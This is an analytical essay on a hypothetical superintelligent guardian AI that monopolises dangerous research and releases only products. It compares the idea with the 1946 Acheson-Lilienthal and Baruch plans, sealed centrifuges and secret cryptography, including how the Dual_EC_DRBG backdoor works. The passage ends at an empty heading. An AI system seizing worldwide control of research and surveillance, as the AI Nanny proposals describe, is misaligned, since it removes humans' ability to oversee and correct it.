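# A guardian AI that does hazardous research itself and releases only the products

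## What would the guardian do, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Some writers on the long-term risks of technology have imagined a superintelligent AI that enforces limits on dangerous technology worldwide. This guardian would close certain areas of research to everyone but itself, and it would be able to enforce the ban in every country. Nobody has built one. Such a ban could deprive people of medicines, materials and machines they badly want, because a field that could produce a catastrophic weapon may also produce these. The guardian could avoid this loss by carrying on the forbidden research alone and releasing the finished products, while withholding the theory and methods behind them. This arrangement can be called product-only release.

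### The dilemma

Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and the rest have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball, meaning that continued technological development will at some point produce a set of capabilities that makes the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is roughly the present order, in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilization even if they suffered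 greatly for it. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

His main illustration changes one fact of physics. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In his version, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Civilization would not last if even one person in a million chose to destroy a city.

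In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is, and treats the answer as a matter of degree. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous mayhem but could not threaten human extinction. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. In 2026, he writes, bioengineering plausibly lets smaller actors cause world-changing destruction with far fewer resources. This version of the question is more useful for thinking about a guardian, which would have to decide field by field where the danger becomes too great, and revise its decisions as circumstances changed.

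The bluntest remedy is to stop inventing. Bostrom finds this "exceedingly unpromising" as a general policy because nearly all invention would have to stop everywhere, and if that succeeded, the permanent stagnation would itself count as an existential catastrophe. He does favour giving up particular lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, which could make bomb material easier to produce in return for slightly cheaper nuclear power. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, goes somewhat further. He thinks the only protection against some "recipes for ruin", instructions for causing catastrophe cheaply and simply, may be to suppress the branches of science that lead to them.

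Uranium enrichment by laser is an easy case because the world would lose so little without it. Tools for designing viruses are a harder case because they could lead to gene therapies and treatments for antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Nielsen points out that these benefits depend on learning to control properties such as immune evasion and how fast a virus spreads. Someone who can reduce those properties can very often increase them. He concludes that a deep enough understanding of reality is "intrinsically dual use". His historical example is quantum mechanics, which contributed to nuclear weapons as well as to semiconductors and modern molecular biology.

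Benefit and danger are sometimes less closely tied than this, as current research on mirror-image biology shows. Many of the molecules of life come in only one of two mirror-image forms. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), mirror-image molecules could make longer-lasting drugs, but a self-replicating mirror bacterium might evade immune systems and natural predators and do catastrophic harm. Such bacteria could produce the drugs, but WHO judges that chemical synthesis could supply enough without them. People could therefore get most of the benefit without creating the organism. It is harder to decide how much of the work leading up to it to allow, and some scientists would stop short of making a mirror ribosome, the molecular machine that would build mirror proteins.

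If banning a field would sacrifice too much, a government might try to keep it secret. Bostrom explores this option in his thought experiment about a nuclear bomb that is easy to make from glass and metal. Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers how to make the bomb and asks his colleagues to stop publishing. Few will listen unless he explains why, but explaining would spread the secret. Suppose the United States then bans nuclear physics outside high-security government laboratories. The excluded physicists wonder what the danger was, and some work it out. An opponent of the ban publishes the secret. Laboratory staff accidentally reveal information, spies carry the secret abroad, and foreign scientists discover it independently. Bostrom calls censorship a stopgap at best. He cites the failure of American agencies to block the publication of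 strong encryption in the 1970s and 1980s, but concedes that a successful suppression might never appear in the public record.

A guardian would change several of these conditions. It would have no disgruntled laboratory staff, and its ban would cover every country, but there would still be excluded physicists.

### The AI Nanny

Bostrom describes, without endorsing it outright, a general remedy that combines global governance with policing so thorough that states could intercept anyone who began to prepare an act of mass destruction. He thinks the two together would make it safe to continue research even in a vulnerable world. This is a problem for any scheme that restricts fields of research, because a guardian that could catch every harmful act in time could leave science open and police only the acts.

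Whether it could do so depends, as Bostrom says of surveillance generally, on how long a weapon takes to deploy, how visible the preparations are, and whether an observer can tell them from innocent activity. A watcher has many chances to detect a plot that needs a year and a specialised laboratory, but hardly any if someone can make the weapon in an afternoon from kitchen materials. The case for restricting knowledge is therefore strongest in fields where weapons can be made that easily, and a guardian that also restricted other fields would need a further reason.

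The best-known proposal for an AI that does the policing comes from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. His *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) describes a system somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. In his journal article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), the AI's task is to prevent or postpone the Singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, and to protect people against the destructive potential of AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) places the proposal among the "one AI" approaches to safety, in which the first powerful AI prevents the creation of others. The paper associates it with a civilization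 much like the present one, but with diseases cured, ageing slowed and goods more plentiful.

Goertzel starts from the premises that halting technological progress is impracticable, that progress lets people do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources, and that people are losing the ability to monitor it. He also assumes that an AI Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could safely launch a Singularity. He considers a permanent or very long restraint on new technology undesirable, so he gives the Nanny a mandate to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

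Goertzel is much less definite about research. The Nanny must help to abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of common goods. It must also stop anyone from developing a technology that could keep it from doing the rest of its job, and some of the cures might well depend on work it has to prevent. Goertzel expects research to continue under the Nanny's protection for all 200 years, but he does not explain who would do the dangerous part or whether anyone else would see the results.

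When David Althaus (2011), in *LINK*, brought the proposal to the discussion site LessWrong, the commenter jimrandomh noticed the gap, observing that the more intelligent successor would itself be a threatening technology and that preparing it would take research and prototyping. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, suggested that the ban probably covered only "unauthorized/unsupervised advancement". On this reading, licensed human scientists would keep working in the dangerous fields under the Nanny's supervision, and would know what they had found. Product-only release instead fills the gap by leaving no human scientists in the field.

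### Product-only release

The scheme has five steps.

1. The guardian forbids outside research in the field. It may have to draw the boundary well before the dangerous result. In the case of mirror life, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, warn that the first successful experiment might also mark the point at which containment becomes impossible, so that prevention has to come before the first organism exists.

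2. The guardian does the research itself, in facilities and on computers that people cannot enter. This keeps the results from people who would misuse them, but it does less about accidents. In the American Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954, the designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. A guardian would presumably make fewer such mistakes. Some experiments would still be too dangerous for it to run.

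3. It screens each candidate product. Besides the usual questions of whether the thing works and is safe in ordinary use, the guardian has to ask what a hostile owner could do with it and how much a skilled analyst could learn by taking it apart.

4. It releases the products that pass, with directions for use and warnings, but without an account of why they work.

5. It watches how people use them, and restricts or recalls a product that turns out to be harmful.

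Much of the case for releasing only products is that the guardian can withdraw them later, by ceasing to supply a drug or taking back a machine. Knowledge can't be withdrawn once people have understood it, a point Bostrom makes by comparing ideas to balls that can be drawn from an urn but not put back. Releasing a product by mistake is therefore easier to correct than releasing knowledge by mistake, unless people have already learned the knowledge from the product.

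Products differ a great deal in what they give people, and three imagined examples show the range. The first is an antiviral drug that works against many viruses, including new ones. To design it, the guardian would need to understand in detail how viruses enter cells and escape the immune system. Someone designing a pandemic would need the same knowledge, but a patient could take the tablet without having any of it.

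The second is a material many times stronger than steel for its weight, which builders could use in bridges, cables and aircraft. It comes from research into atomically precise manufacturing, the construction of objects with every atom in a chosen place. Bostrom says this field might yield a technology that states would have strong incentives to use destructively. The material itself is inert, and its owners can only cut, shape and load it.

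The third product, a general-purpose desktop fabricator, could come from the same field. It would build almost any small object from a digital design and cheap raw materials. Its owners would decide what it makes, so by releasing it the guardian would also be partly releasing every object it could make.

The guardian also has to decide how much of each technology to release, from nothing to a complete explanation. Research on viruses can illustrate each level.

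| Level of release | What people receive | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No benefit from the research | The guardian finds a treatment and keeps it |
| Effect | The result, with the means in the guardian's hands | The guardian's own machines clear a virus from the air of a hospital |
| Sealed object | A thing they can use but cannot open or examine | An implant that doses the patient and destroys its contents if anyone opens it |
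| Open object | A thing they can use, analyse and take apart | A tablet that any chemist can study |
| Recipe | Instructions for making the thing, without the reasons | A manufacturing procedure that a drug factory can follow |
| Full theory | The understanding from which the thing came | An account of viral infection good enough for designing new drugs, or new viruses |

Product-only release in the strict sense covers sealed and open objects. A single arrangement can involve more than one level. For example, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored providers should make DNA to order, so that not just anybody could buy a synthesis machine. The customer would receive the DNA as an open object but get only the effect of the machine. A fabricator that stayed on the guardian's premises and took orders would work the same way, and would be a far more cautious release than a fabricator on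 every desk.

### What the scheme takes for granted

Product-only release assumes that the guardian is aligned, meaning that it wants what is good for people and has no hidden aims of its own. This is a large assumption, and LessWrong's *Nanny AI* records an objection by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that building a safe Nanny AI would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a fully "friendly" AI. Goertzel disagrees, arguing that an AI barred from radically improving itself is far easier to engineer. His reply helps little here because the guardian is a superintelligence, not a mildly superhuman system with capped abilities.

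The guardian must also be far more capable than people, both at research and at judging what a product might do in the wrong hands, but it would still not know everything. In discussing how far superintelligence would speed up science, Nielsen notes that researchers cannot deduce everything from first principles and can learn some facts only by observing over long periods. A guardian might design the antiviral in a day and still need years to learn the drug's long-term effects on people.

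Finally, the guardian must be able to enforce its ban everywhere. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that alignment alone would not be enough, because one well-behaved AI may refuse to help a would-be mass murderer, but other people can build or modify another that will. Enforcement on this scale would probably involve intense surveillance. Bostrom calculates that continuously monitoring the entire world population, at about $140 per person per year, would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He also warns that such a system could help a despotic regime protect itself from rebellion. Assuming alignment sets this danger aside without solving it.

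Each of these assumptions may be false, and anyone deciding whether to build a guardian would have to examine them first. The narrower question is which problems would remain if they were all true. Rival states and fallible staff were problems for the 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal plan, under which an international authority would have done the dangerous atomic work itself. The assumptions remove much of that trouble, but they do not make the public more trustworthy or less curious. The tablet, the material and the fabricator would still go out to billions of people, some of whom would try to learn the hidden science or turn the product into a weapon. The rest would have to decide whether to rely on things they could not explain, which would mean taking on what the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls intellectual debt.

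## Has anyone planned an authority that does the dangerous work itself?

The closest thing to such a plan is *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), which proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would carry out the dangerous parts of atomic work itself and leave the rest to nations and companies. In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under Dean Acheson for a policy on the international control of atomic energy. The committee passed the problem to five consultants: David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority (a public power agency), the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Chester Barnard, Charles Thomas and Harry Winne. Byrnes received their plan on 17 March.

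### Why inspection was not enough

The consultants first considered a more modest plan, under which each country would run its own mines and reactors, promise not to build bombs, and admit inspectors. They rejected it because a reactor that supplies heat can also make plutonium, and they thought no system of inspection could give reasonable security against a government diverting that plutonium. As long as rival nations did the work, the ban would encourage them to cheat.

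Giving the work to a single body meant that inspectors would not have to judge intent. If the Authority alone could lawfully open a uranium mine, the opening of any other mine would be a "red light" in itself, as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* put it, whatever the owner planned to do with the ore. A guardian that banned all outside work in a restricted field would likewise not have to distinguish people seeking cures from people making weapons.

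The consultants were also counting on a secret programme being too large for any country to hide, since it had to run all the way from the mine to the bomb. A theorist with a computer, or a biologist in a small laboratory, would be much harder to notice.

### Where the consultants drew the line

They counted an activity as dangerous if it offered a solution to any of the three main problems of making atomic weapons: getting the raw materials, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality, and turning these into a weapon. An installation counted as dangerous if it solved one of these problems as built or could do so after "subtle alterations". They excluded quantities too small to matter for a bomb.

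Several of the permitted activities depended on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants believed would be hard to use in a bomb. Baruch soon warned that the public overestimated this safeguard. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* divided the work roughly as follows:

| Activity | Who would do it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | The Authority alone | It provides the raw material |
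| Enriching uranium (raising its share of uranium-235), and making and extracting plutonium | The Authority alone | It yields bomb material |
| Research and development on atomic explosives | The Authority alone | It leads directly to weapons |
| Generating power from denatured fuel | Nations and companies, with a licence and some supervision | Turning one reactor's fuel into a few bombs might take two or three years |
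| Running small research reactors | Nations and companies, with a licence | They hold and produce too little material |
| Using radioactive tracers in science and medicine | Anyone | Tracers do not help to make a weapon |

The safe activities depended on the dangerous ones, because only the Authority's plants could make the fuel for the licensed reactors. Those plants would also generate a lot of power as a by-product. The consultants estimated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous one, so about half of all atomic power would remain an international monopoly.

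The Authority would have shared the benefits with outsiders in several forms. It might supply electricity at the edge of its own plants, which counts as a pure effect on the scale of levels of release. It could supply isotopes for other organisations to purify and use. It would lease reactor fuel instead of selling it, so that it still owned the fuel and its inspectors had a right of entry under the lease. A guardian could use similar leases for any product that it might later want back.

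### Why the Authority had to do research

The consultants expected atomic science to keep changing, and the boundary between safe and dangerous work to change with it. They thought an agency that only policed the field would soon know too little to recognise a new danger. Their example was the wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, which was enormous and used huge amounts of electricity. They wrote that enrichment would probably always need a plant that large and that much electricity, but that no law of nature required this, and that whoever was responsible for preventing atomic war had to be the first to know of a better method.

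*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed giving the Authority research on atomic explosives because only the "best informed agency" could tell where the line between dangerous and safe activities should run. If other materials turned out to be usable in weapons, the Authority had to find out first and extend the controls to them. The consultants also doubted that good scientists would join or stay in a body that only inspected and forbade.

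A guardian would have no trouble recruiting, but the argument about being well informed applies fully to it. If it closed a field and stopped studying it, it would gradually lose the ability to tell which outside work was getting close to the danger. It would therefore have to do some hazardous research even if it never released a product. This makes product-only release look more like a use for knowledge the guardian needs anyway than an extra risk taken for the sake of cures. The consultants said that research on explosives might have peaceful by-products, but that these would not be its main purpose.

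They did not settle who could move the line between the Authority's activities and those left to nations. Some changes might need approval from individual nations, others from a United Nations body such as the Security Council, and the Authority's own staff might decide the rest. They also did not say how the Authority would take back an activity that nations were already carrying out when a discovery showed it to be dangerous.

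### Closed plants and open knowledge

The Authority resembles the guardian up to this point, but the consultants took the opposite view of secrecy. They wrote that it would be unwise to exclude outside experts from knowing about the dangerous activities, or even from taking part in them. Once the plan was fully working, there would "no longer be secrets about atomic energy", which they called the firmest basis of security.

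They could be so open because making a bomb takes much more than knowledge. They thought that American theoretical secrets might save a rival a year or so, or perhaps no significant time, and that the rival would still face a major programme lasting many years. The historian Alex Wellerstein's summary of this reasoning, quoted in *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), is that without raw uranium "no amount of knowledge could possibly make an atomic bomb". Openness also had a diplomatic purpose, because governments would not agree to controls unless they knew enough about the field to see that nobody had withheld anything important. The United States would still have released its secrets in stages, starting with theory and keeping back details of weapons until the Authority was ready to work on them.

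Product-only release reverses this arrangement by sharing the products and keeping the knowledge secret. The better approach depends on what a weapon-maker would find hardest to get. If a weapon needs a rare ingredient or a conspicuous factory, a guardian could follow the 1946 pattern and control those while leaving the science open. Bostrom's imagined bomb needs only glass and metal, so a guardian could control only the knowledge of how to make it. Engineered viruses are probably closer to Bostrom's case than to the real atomic bomb, since the equipment is much more widespread than enrichment plants ever were.

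A material bottleneck may also disappear. In 1946 uranium ore seemed scarce enough for one agency to own. By the 1950s, according to Summerscales, prospectors had found so much more that controlling the mines was no longer workable.

The consultants also warned against making the monopoly too broad. If the Authority took over every aspect of atomic energy, they wrote, the result would be "hard to live under". People would resent the restrictions, which would encourage suspicion and deceit and might in time deprive the scheme of the public support its security depended on. They thought it fortunate that so much of the most promising work could safely be left open. Outside work would also keep the Authority's experts in contact with other scientists and protect it from what they called "bureaucratic inbreeding". This advice is harder for a guardian AI to follow, because a ban on knowledge tends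 to cover more than a ban on nuclear plants. People can use radioactive tracers without access to a reactor, but it is harder to teach virology while leaving out the dangerous parts.

The consultants also proposed safeguards that did not depend on the Authority's good character. In the chapter of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* on its organisation, they proposed that a United Nations body oversee it and that nations be thoroughly informed about its operations at all times. They would have spread its plants and stockpiles among many countries, so that a government that seized those on its own soil would gain no decisive lead. They estimated that such a government would need a year or more to produce enough weapons to affect a war.

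### The Baruch Plan and its failure

On the day Byrnes received the report, President Truman asked the financier Bernard Baruch to negotiate for the United States at the United Nations. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Baruch wanted to write his own proposal but came to accept most of the consultants' plan. In his 14 June speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority, its sole right to research on explosives, and the argument that it had to be the best-informed body in the field.

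His main addition was punishment. The consultants had left enforcement out to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch demanded immediate and certain penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto. He reasoned that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, so there would be little time for debate.

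*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes two further changes. Baruch reduced the Authority's role in mining and refining to make room for private industry, and he wanted a survey of Soviet uranium before the United States gave up anything comparable. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its ore, and that the United States was asking it to reveal both before deciding whether to commit to an agreement.

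Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy those they had, and controls would follow. The veto would stay. Neither side compromised. In December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts.

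Historians disagree somewhat about whether a gentler proposal would have done better. Summerscales writes that Soviet officials were cautiously interested in the consultants' version and rejected Baruch's at once. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined". In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb, which was helped by spies at Los Alamos, and many American officials wanted to keep their own bombs as a counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe. Any monitoring thorough enough to reassure American officials would probably have looked to Soviet leaders like a threat to their state's survival. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, which supports the view that a gentler proposal would also have failed.

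The 1946 plan failed because rival states would not consent to it. A guardian able to enforce its rules everywhere would not need their consent in the same way, so the plan's failure is weak evidence about whether a guardian would succeed. The plan offers careful reasoning by well-informed people about whether an Authority could keep ahead of outside science, sensibly redraw the line between dangerous and safe work, and remain tolerable to live under, but none of this was ever tested.

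### A fuel bank in Kazakhstan

In 1953 President Eisenhower launched a less ambitious programme, Atoms for Peace, under which the United States shared some nuclear know-how with countries that promised not to build weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, was to oversee nuclear activities but did not take over the world's uranium or nuclear plants. Summerscales names France, India and Pakistan among the countries that received peaceful assistance and later made bombs. This record counts in favour of supplying products while withholding the technique, as two later arrangements do for enriched uranium.

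Most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for bombs, but a country that can enrich uranium for fuel is close to being able to enrich it for weapons. A government that fears losing its foreign supply has a legitimate reason to build an enrichment plant. To reduce the need for such plants, the IAEA keeps a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, the compound used to make reactor fuel, at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. Fuel made from it could power a large city for three years. According to NS Energy, the reserve was funded by $150 million in voluntary contributions.

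The bank opened in October 2019 and received the last of its stock that December. A country may buy from it only when exceptional circumstances have interrupted the country's fuel supply and it cannot get fuel any other way. The buyer must also have a comprehensive inspection agreement in force with the IAEA, and the agency's board must not be considering any problem with how the buyer has applied that agreement.

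The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* (2024) reports that, according to the plant's operator, no country had asked for any of the bank's uranium by August 2024. A reserve can do its job without being used, but the lack of requests makes it hard to judge whether this one has worked. It is not clear that any government has given up enrichment because the bank exists, and the IAEA does not ask buyers to do so. The offer has not dissuaded Iran, which has a stockpile of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran's uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan signalled in May 2026 that it would take in the stockpile if Iran and the United States reached a deal.

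The bank also leaves its customers much less dependent than a guardian's monopoly would. They can normally buy fuel on a commercial market, which the IAEA takes care not to distort, and Russia and the United States maintain their own reserves. People who relied on a guardian's antiviral would have no other maker.

### Centrifuges that the host may not open

The other arrangement supplies the machine itself. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed, and it uses far less electricity than the wartime plant at Oak Ridge. It is the kind of advance that the consultants of 1946 wanted their Authority to discover first. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands developed the technology together through a company named Urenco. In 2005 the three countries signed the Treaty of Cardiff with France, which allowed the French firm Areva to buy half of a separate business,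 the Enrichment Technology Company. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), this company holds all the classified know-how for designing and manufacturing the centrifuges that Urenco uses.

Areva wanted the centrifuges for a plant at Pierrelatte in France. A press article reposted by the French campaign group Sortir du nucléaire describes the plant as a "black box", meaning that the customer owns and operates it but may not obtain design information about its critical processes. Areva would own half of the company that held the secrets and run its centrifuges without learning how to make them. The same article reports that Russia built three enrichment plants in China on this model in the 1990s.

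The United States also has European centrifuges on its soil. In the 1992 Treaty of Washington, the three Urenco governments and the United States set the conditions for bringing the technology to a plant near Eunice, New Mexico (Congressional Research Service, 2014). Urenco owns the plant, so the United States gets the enriched uranium while Urenco keeps the machines. The arrangement has lasted, and the WISE Uranium Project records an expansion that will add about 15 per cent to the plant's capacity.

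These plants show that large industrial customers will accept, and depend on, equipment they are not allowed to examine. They are weaker evidence that such secrets can be kept from a determined owner. France, China and the United States all had nuclear weapons before the centrifuges arrived, so none of them needed to open one to get a bomb. The suppliers were also partly protecting a commercial lead. The general principle of the centrifuge was public, and the suppliers kept secret only the details of design and manufacture, which is a much smaller secret than a whole field of science.

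Sealing a centrifuge also does not limit what its owner makes with it, because an operator can produce weapons-grade uranium without understanding how the machine works. The four governments dealt with this separately. The UK government's text of the Treaty of Cardiff records Areva's intention to use the process for purposes other than making weapons-grade uranium for nuclear explosives. A guardian that released a sealed desktop fabricator would likewise need rules about what people could make with it and a way to enforce them.

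## What happened when states used secret science without explaining it?

The owners of a sealed centrifuge know the general principle of the machine, but governments have sometimes told the public less than that about the secret science they used. After the Second World War, American hospitals received radioactive materials from a reactor whose design was secret. From the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, influenced the encryption that protects ordinary people's data without explaining its choices. It helped strengthen one public code and probably sabotaged another.

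### Isotopes from Oak Ridge

The X-10 reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, started up in November 1943 as a pilot plant for making plutonium. Its neutrons could also turn ordinary elements into radioactive forms. X-10 could make far more of these radioisotopes than the particle accelerators that had supplied researchers before the war. On 2 August 1946 the laboratory handed over its first civilian shipment, a tiny amount of carbon-14 for a cancer hospital in St Louis. Tens of thousands of shipments followed over the next decade. Doctors used radioactive iodine to diagnose and treat thyroid disease, and biologists used carbon-14 to follow carbon through photosynthesis.

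The radioisotopes that the hospitals received were an open object on the scale of levels of release, because the science behind them was public even though the reactor's details were secret. The hospitals did not know, or need to know, how the reactor worked in detail or how much plutonium it made. They could measure the radiation themselves, and researchers had been publishing on the medical use of radioisotopes since the 1930s. By contrast, doctors who prescribed a guardian's antiviral would have no published theory of how it worked.

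Even so, officials disagreed about what was safe to release. The Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the programme in 1947, checked that applicants had trained staff and suitable equipment. Lewis Strauss, one of its members, dissented from its decision to export isotopes. In 1949 his supporters in Congress criticised a shipment of radioactive iron to a Norwegian defence laboratory that wanted to study steel. Robert Oppenheimer testified that isotopes were less important to a military programme than electronic devices but more important than vitamins.

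The historian Angela Creager shows in *Life Atomic* (2013) that the isotopes were also politically useful, because they gave the Commission a peaceful achievement to show the public while most of its work went into bombs. The secrecy around this kind of reactor had largely ended by 1955, when governments presented much of their reactor technology at a conference in Geneva.

### The unexplained tables in the Data Encryption Standard

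In 1977 the US National Bureau of Standards adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher for unclassified government data that banks and other businesses also used. IBM had designed it and the NSA had reviewed it. The Bureau published every step, so any engineer could build it, but IBM and the NSA kept secret the reasons for the numbers in eight small tables called S-boxes (substitution boxes).

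An S-box replaces six bits (binary digits) with four. The first and last bits of the input select one of four rows, and the middle four select one of sixteen columns. If the input to the first S-box is 011011, the outer bits, 01, select row 1, and the inner bits, 1101, select column 13. The entry there is 5, so the output is 0101.

DES runs the message through sixteen rounds, each of which mixes in part of the key, applies a set of tables called S-boxes and shuffles the result. Every other step is linear, so without the S-boxes an attacker could describe the whole cipher with simple equations and solve them for the key. The cipher's security therefore depended on the S-boxes, and a designer who had hidden a pattern in them might have had a secret way to break it.

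Critics were suspicious partly because the NSA, which gathers intelligence by breaking codes, had taken part in the design. DES also used a key of only 56 bits, while an earlier IBM cipher had used 128. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University estimated in 1977 that a machine costing $20 million could try every key in about a day. Hellman and colleagues had also found structure in the S-boxes that they could not explain. In 1978 a Senate committee reported that the NSA had persuaded IBM that the shorter key was enough, had helped indirectly with the S-boxes, and had certified that it knew of no weakness. The committee published only a summary of its inquiry, so critics could not check these findings either.

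The explanation came from outside. Around 1990 two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a method of attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and watches what happens to the difference. Mixing in the key does not disturb it. If x and x′ are the two inputs, k is the key and ⊕ means "compare bit by bit and write 1 where they differ", then

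(x ⊕ k) ⊕ (x′ ⊕ k) = x ⊕ x′

The key cancels out, so only the S-boxes can now obscure the difference. For any input difference there are 64 possible inputs and 16 possible output differences, so in an even table each output difference would turn up four times, but no real DES table is that even. An attacker looks for output differences that turn up much more often, follows the most likely ones from round to round, and uses them to work out bits of the key.

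Biham and Shamir found that DES resisted this attack surprisingly well. Breaking all sixteen rounds took 2⁴⁷ chosen blocks of text, about 140 trillion, which was too many to be practical. When they replaced the S-boxes with random ones, the cipher usually became much weaker.

Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed the reason in a 1994 article on the strength of DES. The team knew about the attack by 1974 and chose the S-boxes to resist it. One of its rules was that no output difference could occur more than 16 times out of 64. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the rules secret because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries.

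The structure that had worried the critics was thus a protection, but they were right that the key was too short. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. Critics could estimate the danger of a short key from the start because its length was public and the arithmetic was simple, but they had no similar way to judge the tables.

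The secrecy also harmed people who never used DES. Designers elsewhere kept inventing ciphers without knowing about the attack. FEAL, which the Japanese telephone company NTT introduced in 1987, turned out to be badly vulnerable to it.

### The random numbers of Dual_EC_DRBG

In 2006 the same standards body, by then renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a method for generating random numbers called Dual_EC_DRBG. Encryption software needs random numbers to make keys, and anyone who can predict them can read the encrypted traffic. The method came with two fixed values, P and Q, which the NSA had supplied, and the standard did not explain where Q came from.

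P and Q are points on an elliptic curve, whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but recovering the number from the result should be practically impossible when the numbers are large enough. Much internet encryption relies on that difficulty.

The generator holds a secret number s. It multiplies Q by s and outputs most of one coordinate of the resulting point. It then multiplies P by s, and a coordinate of that point becomes the next secret number. Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ. This person sees the output, tries about 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits, and recovers the point sQ. Multiplying it by d gives

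d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

which contains the generator's next secret. From there the eavesdropper can predict all the later output.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, demonstrated this in August 2007, about a year after publication. They did not accuse anyone, since they could show only that the designer might know d. In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden pointed to a deliberate back door. NIST advised against using the generator and later withdrew it. That December, Reuters reported that the security company RSA had accepted $10 million from the NSA in a deal that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. Nobody has published d, and the NSA has not admitted to having it, so the case against the agency is strong but circumstantial.

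The designers could have removed most of the suspicion simply by deriving Q from a public phrase with a fixed procedure, so that nobody could know d. Emails released after the scandal show that a member of the standards group had asked about Q and learned that the NSA had rejected this idea. The designers of DES could not have done the same with their S-boxes, because random tables would have been weaker. A guardian could take this precaution wherever its choice of a number was arbitrary, without revealing any restricted science.

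If the generator did contain a back door, its owner lost control of it. The network equipment maker Juniper Networks used the generator in its firewalls with its own Q. In 2015 the company announced that it had found unauthorised code in its products, and outside researchers worked out that an intruder had swapped in a different Q in 2012.

### The discovery that GCHQ kept

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, gave the public no product at all from its secret research on encryption. Until the 1970s, anyone who wanted to send a coded message first had to share a secret key with the recipient. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ argued that this was unnecessary in principle, and in 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a way to do without it using two large prime numbers. Anyone who has the number made by multiplying the primes together can encrypt a message, but only someone who knows the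 two primes can decrypt it. Malcolm Williamson soon added a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line.

GCHQ told the NSA about the work but made little use of it, partly because the computers of the time were slow. Academics then rediscovered the methods and published them. Diffie and Hellman published the general idea and a method like Williamson's in 1976, and in 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described RSA, which was essentially the system Cocks had found. Online banking and shopping were built on these published versions. GCHQ acknowledged its own work only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

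GCHQ kept the method officially secret for about 25 years, but this kept it from the public for only about four. The agency gained little from the secrecy. It also probably could not have released the right products, since hardly anyone in 1973 imagined commerce between strangers over computer networks.

### The warnings of December 2026

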